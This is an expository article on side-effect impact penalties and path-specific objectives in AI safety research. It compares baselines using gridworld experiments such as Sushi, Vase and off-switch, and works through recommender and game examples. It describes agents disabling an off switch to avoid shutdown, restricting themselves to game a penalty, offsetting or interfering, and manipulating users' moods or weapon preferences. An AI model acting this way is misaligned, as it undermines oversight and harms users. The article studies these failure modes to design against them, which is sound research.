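In the news app, suppose the baseline mood is calm and the deviation is 1 whenever the user is agitated. With an impact penalty, politics is worth $9-\beta$ and sports is worth 5, so the app still agitates the user if $\beta$ is below 4. With a path-specific objective, politics is worth 4 and sports 5, so the app shows sports, and there is no weight to tune. Now suppose something else upsets the user, such as bad news from a friend, and the baseline mood remains calm. The app can then reduce its impact penalty by calming the user down, whether or not the user wants that.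 With the path-specific objective, it gains nothing by changing the user's mood.

### Three starting points

Impact penalties commonly use one of three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

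For a driver an hour into a journey, the starting state is the road as it was at departure. Initial inaction is the road as it would be now if the driver had stayed at home. Stepwise inaction is the same journey up to now, but with the driver having just let go of the controls.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency* and point out that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world came to be usefully arranged. The starting-state baseline assumes that things were already in good order when the agent began. Initial inaction assumes that the processes already under way, such as a conveyor belt carrying food to a customer, were going to produce good results. Stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, so the latest state is the best guide.

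### Sushi, vases and off switches

*Penalizing side effects* first appeared in 2018, and a later version compares all three baselines. Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind trained simple agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, using tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring after 9,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. For each penalty, they tried eight values of its weight, $\beta$, between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true objective. A real-world designer couldn't choose the weight this way, so the results show whether a baseline can work when its weight is right.

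They combined each baseline with three measures of deviation. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed. Relative reachability averages the loss of access to every possible state. If $b_x$ is how easily the agent could reach state $x$ from the baseline state, $c_x$ is how easily it can reach $x$ from the current state, and there are $N$ states, the measure is

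$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max(b_x-c_x,\,0).$$

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent knock the dish off, for a score of 0. The sushi was uneaten at the start, so this baseline would have penalized the agent if the person ate it. Preventing a change that the agent did not cause is called interference. Both inaction baselines avoided it, because the person also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

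In the Vase world, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. With the initial inaction baseline, many of the agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, which means undoing the agent's effects so that the world returns to the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start, so the agent is penalized at every later step that the vase is intact. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because, once the vase is off the belt, it stays intact if the agent does nothing next.

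| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interference, except with unreachability | no offsetting | leaves the switch alone |
| Initial inaction | no interference | offsetting with most measures | depends on the measure |
| Stepwise inaction | no interference | no offsetting | not tested |

The exceptions come from the way the agent measures deviation. In the Sushi world, unreachability with the starting-state baseline caused no interference because the agent can never restore the starting state. Krakovna explains on the podcast AXRP that knocking the dish off the belt doesn't return the dish and the agent to where they started. The penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't influence what the agent does. She calls this an artefact of the gridworld, so it isn't a point in favour of unreachability. Unreachability also failed a separate test under every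 baseline, because it penalised pushing a box into a corner no more than pushing it somewhere it could be moved back from.

In the Vase world, offsetting disappeared under initial inaction when the measure counted only losses of access and ignored how long a state takes to reach. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this measure does not penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset. Every measure that also counted gains produced offsetting. Attainable utility counting only losses sometimes avoided it, which the researchers attributed to the agent not having finished learning.

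The off-switch test used a world in which the agent is shut down before it reaches its goal unless it disables a switch. With an initial inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility could lead the agent to disable the switch if they penalised only lost options. The agent is shut down in the baseline, so staying on counts as a gain in options and isn't penalised. Versions that penalised every change led the agent to leave the switch alone.

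The missing stepwise result comes from Turner and colleagues, who designed this world. Their agent combined stepwise inaction with a measure that counts every change in attainable utility, and it passed this test and four others, including tests of interference and offsetting. The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline. In *Penalizing side effects*, no agent with that baseline disabled the switch, and the researchers suggest this is because disabling it is irreversible. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the agent with that baseline disabled the switch unless the penalty was heavy enough to also keep it from ever finishing an ordinary task.

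In the comments on the post Krakovna signed as Vika, adamShimi suggested comparing both the result of acting and the baseline with the present state. Turner liked the idea but replied that it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on now and able to stay on would be heavily penalized for letting someone switch it off, since being off is very different from the present state.

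### A definition of interference

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a formal definition. Suppose the agent receives an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Set the reward for its current task to zero and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total extra reward from following policy $\pi$. There is an interference incentive if some policy does better than the baseline policy $\pi'$:

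$$W_{\pi_{int}}(s_0)>W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In other words, an agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can treat as sushi on a plate and an empty plate. The agent can guard the sushi or do nothing, in which case someone eats it and nobody can bring it back. Let $F_0$ be the probability that a future task needs the sushi, $F_1$ the probability that it needs an empty plate, and $\gamma$ the discount for each step a task takes. While the sushi is there, the extra reward is proportional to $F_0+\gamma F_1$, because emptying the plate would take one step. Once someone has eaten it, the extra reward is proportional to $F_1$. The agent therefore guards the sushi if $F_0>(1-\gamma)F_1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, it does so unless the future task is at least ten times as likely to need an empty plate as to need the sushi.

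To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduce an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once the reference agent could also have finished it. The reference agent has no sushi, so under this rule guarding the sushi earns $\gamma F_1$, while leaving it alone earns $F_1$. They prove that this method removes interference incentives in any deterministic world, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

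### Effects that arrive later

The simplest stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, when the agent compares dropping it with doing nothing. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break no matter what the agent did on its last step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from some point onwards. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state, with the vase in the air, and another from the baseline state, with the vase still in the agent's hand. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent receives a penalty for the difference when it lets go.

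*Penalizing side effects* sums the comparison over all future steps. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to some standard $x$, such as how easily the agent could reach a state with an intact vase, the rollout value is

$$RV_x(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big).$$

Suppose an intact vase counts as 1 and a broken one as 0. The baseline rollout, in which the vase never breaks, has a value of 1. If the vase breaks after two steps, the actual rollout has a value of $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)=1-\gamma^2$, so the difference is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 with $\gamma=0.9$. If it breaks after $n$ steps, the difference is $\gamma^n$, so the penalty shrinks as the delay grows. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens later.

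Their off-switch example shows how much a rollout can change the penalty. Suppose the only measure of impact is how long the agent could stay on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch now, its future is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with their discount of 0.996. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, and its future is worth 249, so the simple stepwise penalty for disabling the switch now is 1. With a rollout, the agent in the baseline keeps doing nothing, so the switch ends the episode there and the penalty is close to 250.

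A rollout that assumes inaction can also exaggerate the harm in an ordinary plan. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but not the agent's preparations for landing, so the agent is penalized for a fall it was going to avoid. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action, which would make the penalty depend on what the agent is likely to do next.

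### The door and the red light

Rollouts do not solve the problem when a task requires the agent to start something harmful that it could later stop. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door as it leaves.

With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent pays for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is what will follow from doing nothing. Leaving the door open therefore costs nothing more, and the agent gets no refund for closing it. Initial inaction compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left home and the vase is safe. The following figures count a broken vase as 1 and ignore every other difference:

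| Penalty | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, every change | 1 | 2 |
| Initial inaction, without rollouts | 1 at each step once the vase has broken | 0 |

In the second row, the agent has an incentive not to save the vase, which is worse than indifference. Saving the vase changes what would now happen by default, so an agent penalized for every change receives an extra penalty for closing the door.

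Krakovna's post gives a second example, with a car driving down a straight road. The agent has to accelerate to get anywhere, and after that a no-op keeps the car moving at a constant speed. Further along, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to stop and might be penalized for stopping. Under initial inaction, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

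In the comments, Stuart Armstrong took this example as evidence that an impact measure must account for what things mean to people, since killing a pedestrian is terrible and startling a pigeon into flight is not. Krakovna replied that it instead shows that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, large or small, while the measure of deviation should make the pedestrian count for more than the pigeon.

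### Which effects the agent should undo

These examples changed Krakovna's mind. She says on AXRP that she had concluded from the Vase world that stepwise inaction was clearly better than initial inaction. But closing the door is also offsetting, and the designer wants the agent to do it. Stepwise inaction removes both good and bad offsetting, while initial inaction encourages both. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* therefore recommends starting the baseline policy at the beginning of the episode.

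In Krakovna's account, the agent should undo effects that were only a means to its task and keep those that are part of its purpose. It opens the door only to get to the shop, but it takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raises harder cases. An agent that builds a nuclear power station should clean up the pollution, but an agent that finds a cure for cancer shouldn't shorten the lives of the people it saves. Both the pollution and the longer lives follow from completing the task.

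Krakovna proposes using initial inaction as the baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that matter. In the Vase world, the agent received a reward of 50 once, for the rescue. If it then receives a penalty of 2 for each step the vase stays intact, and 17 steps remain, keeping the vase would bring a total penalty of 34, so the agent breaks it. If the designer instead gives a reward of 3 for each step the vase is intact, keeping it brings a net gain of 1 per step, so the agent leaves it alone. Krakovna argues that this is a fair division of labour, since a reward function should specify what the agent is meant to achieve.

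Filan doubts that anyone could list all the good consequences of a cure for cancer in a reward function, and Krakovna agrees that this is difficult. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to her proposal:

- A state in which the task is complete can still have bad side effects, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore them. With a reward of 5 per step, the agent would keep the vase even if doing so caused other damage that cost it 2 more per step.
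- Many tasks have no finished state to reward. A system that runs a chemical plant earns rewards continually for production.
- An agent that earns rewards for as long as its task remains complete has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The last objection is the most troubling for a safety method. An agent that earns 3 per step gains 30 by staying on for ten extra steps, whereas one that earns 50 once gains nothing more from the task by staying on.

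If the designer can't change the reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the vase is off the belt, the comparison restarts from that state, so the intact vase becomes the default. The door remains part of the comparison until the agent finishes its shopping. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. An agent that earned small rewards for progress would keep restarting its baseline and escape responsibility for the open door. The method also still needs rollouts at each restart. Krakovna calls restarting at task completion "a bit hacky" on the podcast and regards the right baseline as an open problem.

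Lindner and colleagues sketch another solution that uses a causal graph. The baseline would stop the agent from interfering with the direct causal consequences of the goal state but let it undo everything else. This gives the right answer for the vase and the door but seems to give the wrong one for the power station. The rule would stop the agent from cleaning up the pollution, because pollution is a consequence of having a working plant and a causal graph can't show which consequences people wanted.

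Stepwise inaction has the practical advantage that the agent can compute it from the previous state alone. Initial inaction also requires knowing how many steps have passed since the start, which standard learning methods handle less easily. Krakovna suggests sampling one baseline state from the initial rollout, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction.

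### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong also objected, in his comments on Vika's post, that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if what it wants now conflicts with what it will want later, so it may have reason to limit its own future choices.

In his example, a robot earns a reward $r$ for reaching a blue button, discounted by $\gamma$ for each step it takes. The impact penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, which is worth $p\gamma^n$ from $n$ steps away. Any move that brings the robot closer to the red button or takes it further away costs it the change in that value. The direct route to the blue button passes near the red one. The robot can also, at no cost in time, block itself from moving south for a while, which puts the red button out of reach. With $r=10$, $p=1$, $\gamma=0.8$ and a block lasting 40 turns, its options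 are:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route: 8 steps, passing 3 steps from the red button | 1.68 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Detour: 46 steps, never closer than 7 steps to the red button | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block southward moves, then take the direct route | 1.68 | 0.21 | 1.47 |

On the direct route, the robot incurs one penalty as it approaches the red button and another as it leaves. With the block in place, it can't reach the red button for 43 steps wherever it stands, so walking past makes no difference and its only penalty is for the block.

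The robot had no reason to press the red button. It restricts itself only to change the calculation of what it could have done. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.95$, the robot would lose 0.59 by restricting itself and 0.32 by taking the direct route, so it would not restrict itself.

Although Armstrong's comment mentions only stepwise inaction, the argument applies to all three baselines. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines compare the robot with one that has stayed seven steps from the red button. A robot three steps away is penalized for being closer, and it could avoid the penalty by making sure that it needed at least seven turns to reach the button. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because the problem comes from a measure of deviation that depends on what the agent could achieve if it tried. A penalty based only on the state of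 the world would not change when the robot lost the ability to move south, provided that the description of the world left out the robot's abilities. Otherwise, losing that ability would itself be a change of state.

### Using the same chance events

So far, doing nothing has had only one possible outcome. Suppose instead that an agent is standing in a room, and a person comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person when this happens, or break the vase itself when it doesn't.

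If the baseline is an average over everything that might have happened, the vase is 90% intact in it. Suppose the agent pays only for losses compared with the baseline:

| What happens | Penalty with an average baseline | Penalty with the same chance events |
|---|---|---|
| The person breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0 |
| The agent stops the person | 0 | 0 |
| The person stays away and the agent breaks the vase | 0.9 | 1 |
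| The person stays away and the vase survives | 0 | 0 |

With the average baseline, the agent saves 0.9 by stopping the person, so it has an incentive to interfere. If the baseline uses the same chance events as the real world, as nested responses already do, it contains a broken vase whenever the person was going to break one, and the incentive disappears.

This is easy in a simulator, where the designer can run the default policy with the same random seed. Krakovna says on AXRP that it is unclear how the method would apply in the real world, where nobody can replay the morning to see whether the person would have come in. She hasn't found a satisfactory definition of interference for worlds with chance events.

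Lindner and colleagues consider the opposite approach, following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein. In a chaotic world, even a small movement eventually changes the weather, so any action takes the world far from any single baseline history. A heavy penalty for that difference would stop the agent from acting at all, while a light one would fail to prevent real damage. They propose comparing how probable outcomes are under the agent's actions and under the baseline. If moving around doesn't make storms more likely, it has no measured impact.

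Comparing two probabilities also avoids the mistake in the table, where a single outcome is compared with an average. But it can hide interference. Suppose the agent always stops the person, then breaks the vase in one in nine of the cases where the person would have stayed away anyway. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, so the comparison shows no impact, even though the agent has changed the outcome in 20% of cases.

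*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this kind of cancellation by defining harm for individuals. For an action $a$ that does better on average than $a'$, the harm rate among people in state $x$ is

$$HR(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y_t(a)-Y_t(a')<0\mid X_t=x\big).$$

The definition compares two outcomes for the same person, so benefits to some people can't hide harm to others. It starts the comparison at the current state, as stepwise inaction does. If an earlier action made someone worse off, that loss is part of $x$ and does not count again.

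### What recent work uses

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise comparison for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019: it doesn't penalize the agent repeatedly for one action, and it doesn't penalize inaction. The paper's penalty compares the value of an action with the value of inaction in the same state and counts only negative effects.

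*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, also compares each action with a no-op at the same step. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for a component that the contract lists, such as a ledger or a database, and the agent can't undo the change freely and at once. Payments, emails and trades count, but the agent's internal reasoning doesn't. A contract can specify the no-op precisely, which makes the meaning of inaction less ambiguous. But the step-by-step comparison could still miss delayed effects, like those of an open door. If an agent places a recurring order, the next payment will go out by default, so failing to cancel it doesn't count as a side effect at that step.

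*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but allows any scoring function and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent runs, with guarantees on how often violations occur. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) judges an agent's performance against a reference value, which it distinguishes from the baselines used to measure side effects. It cites a related proposal by Kosoy (2021), in which the reference is the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. For systems with a human operator, handing over every decision could be a more natural form of inaction than a no-op.

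### Restarting the baseline of a path-specific objective

A path-specific objective involves the same choice of starting time. Suppose a user was calm when they joined the news app, but a year later they arrive agitated, and they will stay that way for weeks whatever the app shows. The designer could fill in their mood on the first day, their mood today, or the mood they would have had today if the app had shown sports all year. The app's choice then depends on the baseline and, for the last one, on what agitated the user:

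| Mood filled in | A local election agitated the user | The app agitated the user |
|---|---|---|
| First day | calm, so the app shows sports | calm, so the app shows sports |
| Today | agitated, so the app shows politics | agitated, so the app shows politics |
| Today, after a simulated year of sports | agitated, so the app shows politics | calm, so the app shows sports |

A baseline frozen on the first day ignores legitimate change, such as a user's years of practice at chess, and one restarted from today includes all the influence the app has already had. Only the simulated year separates the two causes, and it corresponds to initial inaction with sports as the default. It is also the hardest to calculate, because the designer has to simulate a whole year of the user's life, using the same chance events, to know that the election would still have upset this particular person.

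With a path-specific objective, the starting date determines only which user mood the agent plans for. The agent gets no credit for repairing the user's mood under any of these baselines, because the route through mood is blocked for improvements as well as harm. Under an impact penalty, by contrast, the initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door or calm a user it has agitated.

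Restarting the baseline can also bring back the incentive to agitate the user, depending on how the designer adds up the rewards. In the objective that Farquhar and colleagues define, each decision uses one baseline for the whole future. Suppose a designer instead resets the baseline to the user's current mood each day, records that day's reward, and trains an ordinary agent to maximise the total. If the user is calm today and today's content determines tomorrow's mood, showing sports on both days earns $5+5=10$ clicks. Showing politics on both days earns $4+9=13$, because tomorrow's calculation starts with an agitated user. The agent loses one click today but gains four tomorrow, so it has an incentive to agitate the user.

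Using one baseline for the whole future removes that incentive, but it can make the agent's plans conflict with those of its later self, as with Armstrong's robot. Suppose the app freezes the user's present mood at each decision, the user is calm today, and an election result agitates them overnight. Tomorrow's agent will plan for an agitated user and show politics, but today's agent plans for a calm user, so it values showing politics tomorrow at 4 clicks and showing sports at 5. It would give up as much as one click today to stop tomorrow's agent from showing politics.

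A compromise is to restart the baseline only occasionally, as Krakovna suggests doing after a task reward. A recommender's baseline could restart once a year or whenever users review their own settings. The agent's actions should not affect the timing, because the agent could then gain by changing the user and bringing the next restart forward. A yearly restart meets this condition, but a restart after each settings review does not if the app can prompt users to do the review.

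## Why influence can remain when the incentive is gone

An agent with no incentive to change people's tastes may change them anyway. With the mixed feed as its default, the recommender from the first section still shows everyone the outrage feed, because people click on outrage more often whatever their tastes. It gains nothing by giving anyone a taste for outrage. But half of its users are susceptible, so the share with that taste rises from 20% to 70%.

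There are three separate claims that one might make about an agent and a delicate state $Z$:

- The agent has no incentive to change $Z$.
- The agent does not change $Z$.
- $Z$ comes to no harm.

A baseline supports only the claim that the agent has no incentive to change the delicate state. The agent may still change it as a side effect. It can also change the state without harming the user, as when an app changes someone's tastes by teaching them chess, and a user can be upset by something the app didn't cause, such as bad news from a friend.

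An impact penalty would give the agent a reason to preserve people's preferences. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue that an agent without that reason is often preferable, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

Sometimes removing the incentive is enough to change what the agent does. A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives*, the post by Armstrong and Gorman, describes an agent that picks five posts for a user, who has to click a link to reach each one. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but after clicking on one panda post will click on all the later ones. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get $0.4\times5=2$, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If the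 agent calculates with the user's original opinion of pandas, the panda posts would get only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

This result depends on the numbers. If the user clicked on a first panda post 60% of the time, both agents would show pandas, and both would change the user's opinion.

### A combination that nobody observes

Armstrong and Gorman describe a different failure, in which the agent chooses the manipulative action because of what it predicts about a situation that never occurs. Their example is based on a patented technique for mobile games. The game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys one.

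Suppose an AI picks the opponent, and the AI's reward is the amount the player spends. The designer doesn't want the AI to increase its reward by changing $R$, the player's ranking of the weapons, so the designer uses the original ranking to calculate purchases in the objective. The player's skill, $K$, is on a permitted path, and only $K$ and $R$ affect what the player buys.

In the harmless version, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that works equally well. Losing to either teaches the player the same thing about using swords. To evaluate the flashy opponent, the AI has to estimate what a player with this skill and the original ranking would buy. It has data on such players, because the longsword opponent produces them. They buy the cheaper sword, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

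Now replace the flashy sword with an equally good but expensive mace. Players handle a mace differently from a sword, so losing to one changes their skill as well as their ranking. With invented prices of 5 coins for the longsword and 20 for the mace:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | original | 5 |
| Mace | mace | favours the mace | 20 |
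| Mace | mace | original | never observed |

Calculating the objective requires the figure missing from the last row, and two models that fit all the data predict different values for it. The model in which ranking determines the purchase predicts 5 coins, which gives the AI no reason to prefer the mace opponent. The model in which skill determines the purchase predicts 20 coins, so the AI chooses the mace opponent, as it would have without the block.

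So does any mixture of the two. Let $k=1$ if the player has learned to use a mace and $r=1$ if the player favours the mace, with both 0 otherwise. For any weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the formula

$$5+15\,[wk+(1-w)r]$$

gives the right price in both observed rows, because $k$ and $r$ are always equal there. For the missing row it gives $5+15w$. The AI therefore chooses the mace opponent unless its model gives skill no weight at all. A learner that divided the credit equally would predict 12.5 coins. Observing a million more players wouldn't help if skill and ranking always changed together. Changing the default to the mace opponent wouldn't help either, since the AI would then need to know what players with sword skills buy when they favour the mace.

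Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why players buy the mace. If they buy it because they have learned to use it, the AI is using a path that the designer permitted. But if they buy it because of the ranking, the AI's model is wrong and it benefits from the influence that the designer tried to block. In both cases, the player ends up overrating the mace. One commenter couldn't tell whether the fault in the example was that the AI maximised purchases or that it manipulated the ranking.

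### The reply and Armstrong's answer

Tom Everitt replied for the researchers who had proposed the method. They agreed that an agent without a control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. In *Agent Incentives*, they had renamed the control incentive an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from such side effects.

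Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be some subtleties.

Everitt's point holds formally. In the model where skill determines the purchase, the ranking has no effect on utility, so the AI has no incentive to control it. But this doesn't protect the player, because skill is a perfect proxy for ranking and the AI chooses the same opponent a manipulator would. Armstrong's answer matters more to a designer who has to learn the model from data.

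Other commenters discussed blocking skill as well as ranking. In the post's version of the game, this would leave the AI with nothing to maximise, because the opponent affects purchases only through those two variables. A commenter objected that real games have other channels. For example, an opponent might steal all the player's possessions and force the player to buy replacements, so the AI could still increase purchases by choosing the thief. The designer could block that channel and others, but each block would make the AI less able to do its job, and the commenter remarked that it would eventually be easier to pick opponents with a random number generator.

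Armstrong and Gorman mention avoiding the problem by fixing a random future event instead of something in the player's mind. Such an event is independent of everything the AI does now, so no other variable can stand in for it. This approach suits a switch controlled by a random device, but a player's ranking of weapons is not a random future event.

### Learning from unusual people

With enough players, the missing combination will probably turn up. Someone will lose to the mace, learn to use one, and keep the original ranking. The algorithm that Armstrong and Gorman analyse would then rely on these players. Written for this example, with $p$ for the AI's choice of opponent, $U$ for the amount spent and $U_c$ for the amount in the AI's calculation, it sets

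$$P(U_c=u\mid \pi=p,\,R_0=r_0)=P(U=u\mid \pi=p,\,R=r_0).$$

The right-hand side describes players whose ranking was still $r_0$ after the match, and the algorithm uses their purchases to predict everyone's. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices how powerful the weapons are, so the defeat doesn't change their ranking. If artists are the only players whose ranking stays at $r_0$, the AI predicts 20 coins from everyone and matches everyone with the mace.

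The equation conditions on the ranking, so it selects a particular kind of player. Pearl's construction sets the ranking by intervention and keeps the same player. In his follow-up, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong acknowledges that the earlier post assumed counterfactuals based on conditioning, which he calls "evidential", and that other kinds of counterfactual have different consequences.

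An intervention defines the nested response correctly, but estimating that response from data requires a further assumption. Statisticians usually assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the mediator's value under one action is independent of the outcome under the other. The artist violates this assumption, because the indifference to power that keeps the ranking fixed goes with a taste for handsome weapons. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that randomization cannot enforce the assumption and that no data can falsify it.

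### How far the default is from usual behaviour

The choice of default affects how much of the necessary data exists. To evaluate politics with the mood that sports would produce, the designer of the news app needs to have seen calm people reading politics. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, state it for natural effects. If $M$ is the mediator, $a$ the actual action, $a^*$ the reference and $c$ a group of similar people, then

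$$P(M=m\mid a,c)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad P(M=m\mid a^*,c)>0.$$

Every mediator value that occurs under the reference must also occur under the actual action. *Multiply Robust Causal Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (2021) notes that without this overlap, one can learn the comparison only by extrapolating.

Reversing the reference can determine whether a study has the data it needs. Chatton and colleagues analysed a survey of 6,224 students to test whether childhood exposure to violence leads to violence towards dating partners, and whether religious involvement carries part of the effect. One calculation gives exposed students the religious involvement they would have had without exposure, but several subgroups lacked the data for this. For example, none of the 16 exposed students who were at least 45 and had fathers with little education reported the lowest level of involvement,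 while 18% of similar unexposed students did. The opposite calculation, which gives unexposed students the involvement they would have had with exposure, had no such gaps. Chatton and colleagues suggest using the version with better data.

For an agent's designer, that advice is risky. Suppose a news app has a record of 10,000 sessions in which users saw politics, and politics left only 1% of them calm. The designer can weight the sessions so that each mood appears as often as it would under the default. If $p(z)$ is the share of recorded sessions with mood $z$ and $q(z)$ is the share under the default, then $n$ weighted sessions contain about as much information as

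$$\frac{n}{\sum_z q(z)^2/p(z)}$$

ordinary ones.

| Users the default leaves calm | Ordinary sessions the record is worth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 5,500 |
| 50% | about 400 |
| 100% | 100 |

The default with the best data agitates users as much as politics already does. A default that would leave everyone calm relies on data from 100 sessions, and the people who stay calm while reading politics may be as unusual as the artist. A designer who chooses the default with the best data may therefore train the agent to plan for agitated users.

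The blocked path also needs a starting value for each user, which can be hard to obtain. The commenter with the panda example points out that a recommender can rarely infer a person's original opinions from their past clicks alone. Platforms therefore combine data from many users, which makes it hard to separate original opinions from those the platform has already changed. The single-post training data that Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggested would avoid this problem, but there would be much less of it, and recommendations would probably be worse.

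### Stability

Even a perfect estimate of the blocked path establishes only the claim about incentives. For the claim about harm, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet.

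They draw a parallel with computing, where a safe system withstands ordinary mistakes and a secure one withstands attackers. Making someone type "Delete my_repo" before deleting their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are safe but not secure, because they remove the motive to attack but don't prevent accidents.

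Finding one ordinary behaviour that damages a state, such as showing outrage to people who click on it, is enough to show that the state is not stable. Proving stability would require ruling out such damage for every behaviour the agent might plausibly adopt. A delicate state can't be stable under every possible behaviour, because by definition some actions can easily harm it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

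They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, or for those that already withstand competing pressures. They suggest political preferences as an example of the second kind, since most people can think critically and many sources try to influence them in different directions. But they also say that the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might be the same content that would radicalise them. A recommender that only tried to interest this user would then do the same damage as one that tried to radicalise them.

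### The recommender simulation

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation picks users, choosing loyal types more often, and a small neural network picks an article type for each. If the user clicks, that type of user becomes more loyal. Users become more interested in the type of article they were shown, whether or not they click. Farquhar and colleagues treat interests as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state.

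The networks learn to predict clicks, which gives them no direct incentive to plan ahead. That incentive comes from a second process, population-based training, which copies the best-scoring networks over the worst ones every 10 steps. A network that has made its users more predictable scores better and gets copied. Krueger and colleagues found that this second process made the recommenders accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in networks with accuracy above 60%.

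Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which networks to copy. They calculated it with one of three substitutes for the users' current interests: their initial interests, the interests that random articles would have produced, or interests that develop by a fixed rule.

They ran each version for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds and measured how far users' interests moved from where they started. All three baselines reduced this drift by similar amounts, though the random policy reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

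Even so, interests continued to drift, as they did when the recommender chose articles at random and learned nothing. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it shows people the same topics more often. Some of the influence therefore comes from recommending accurately, and no baseline for the second process could remove that part.

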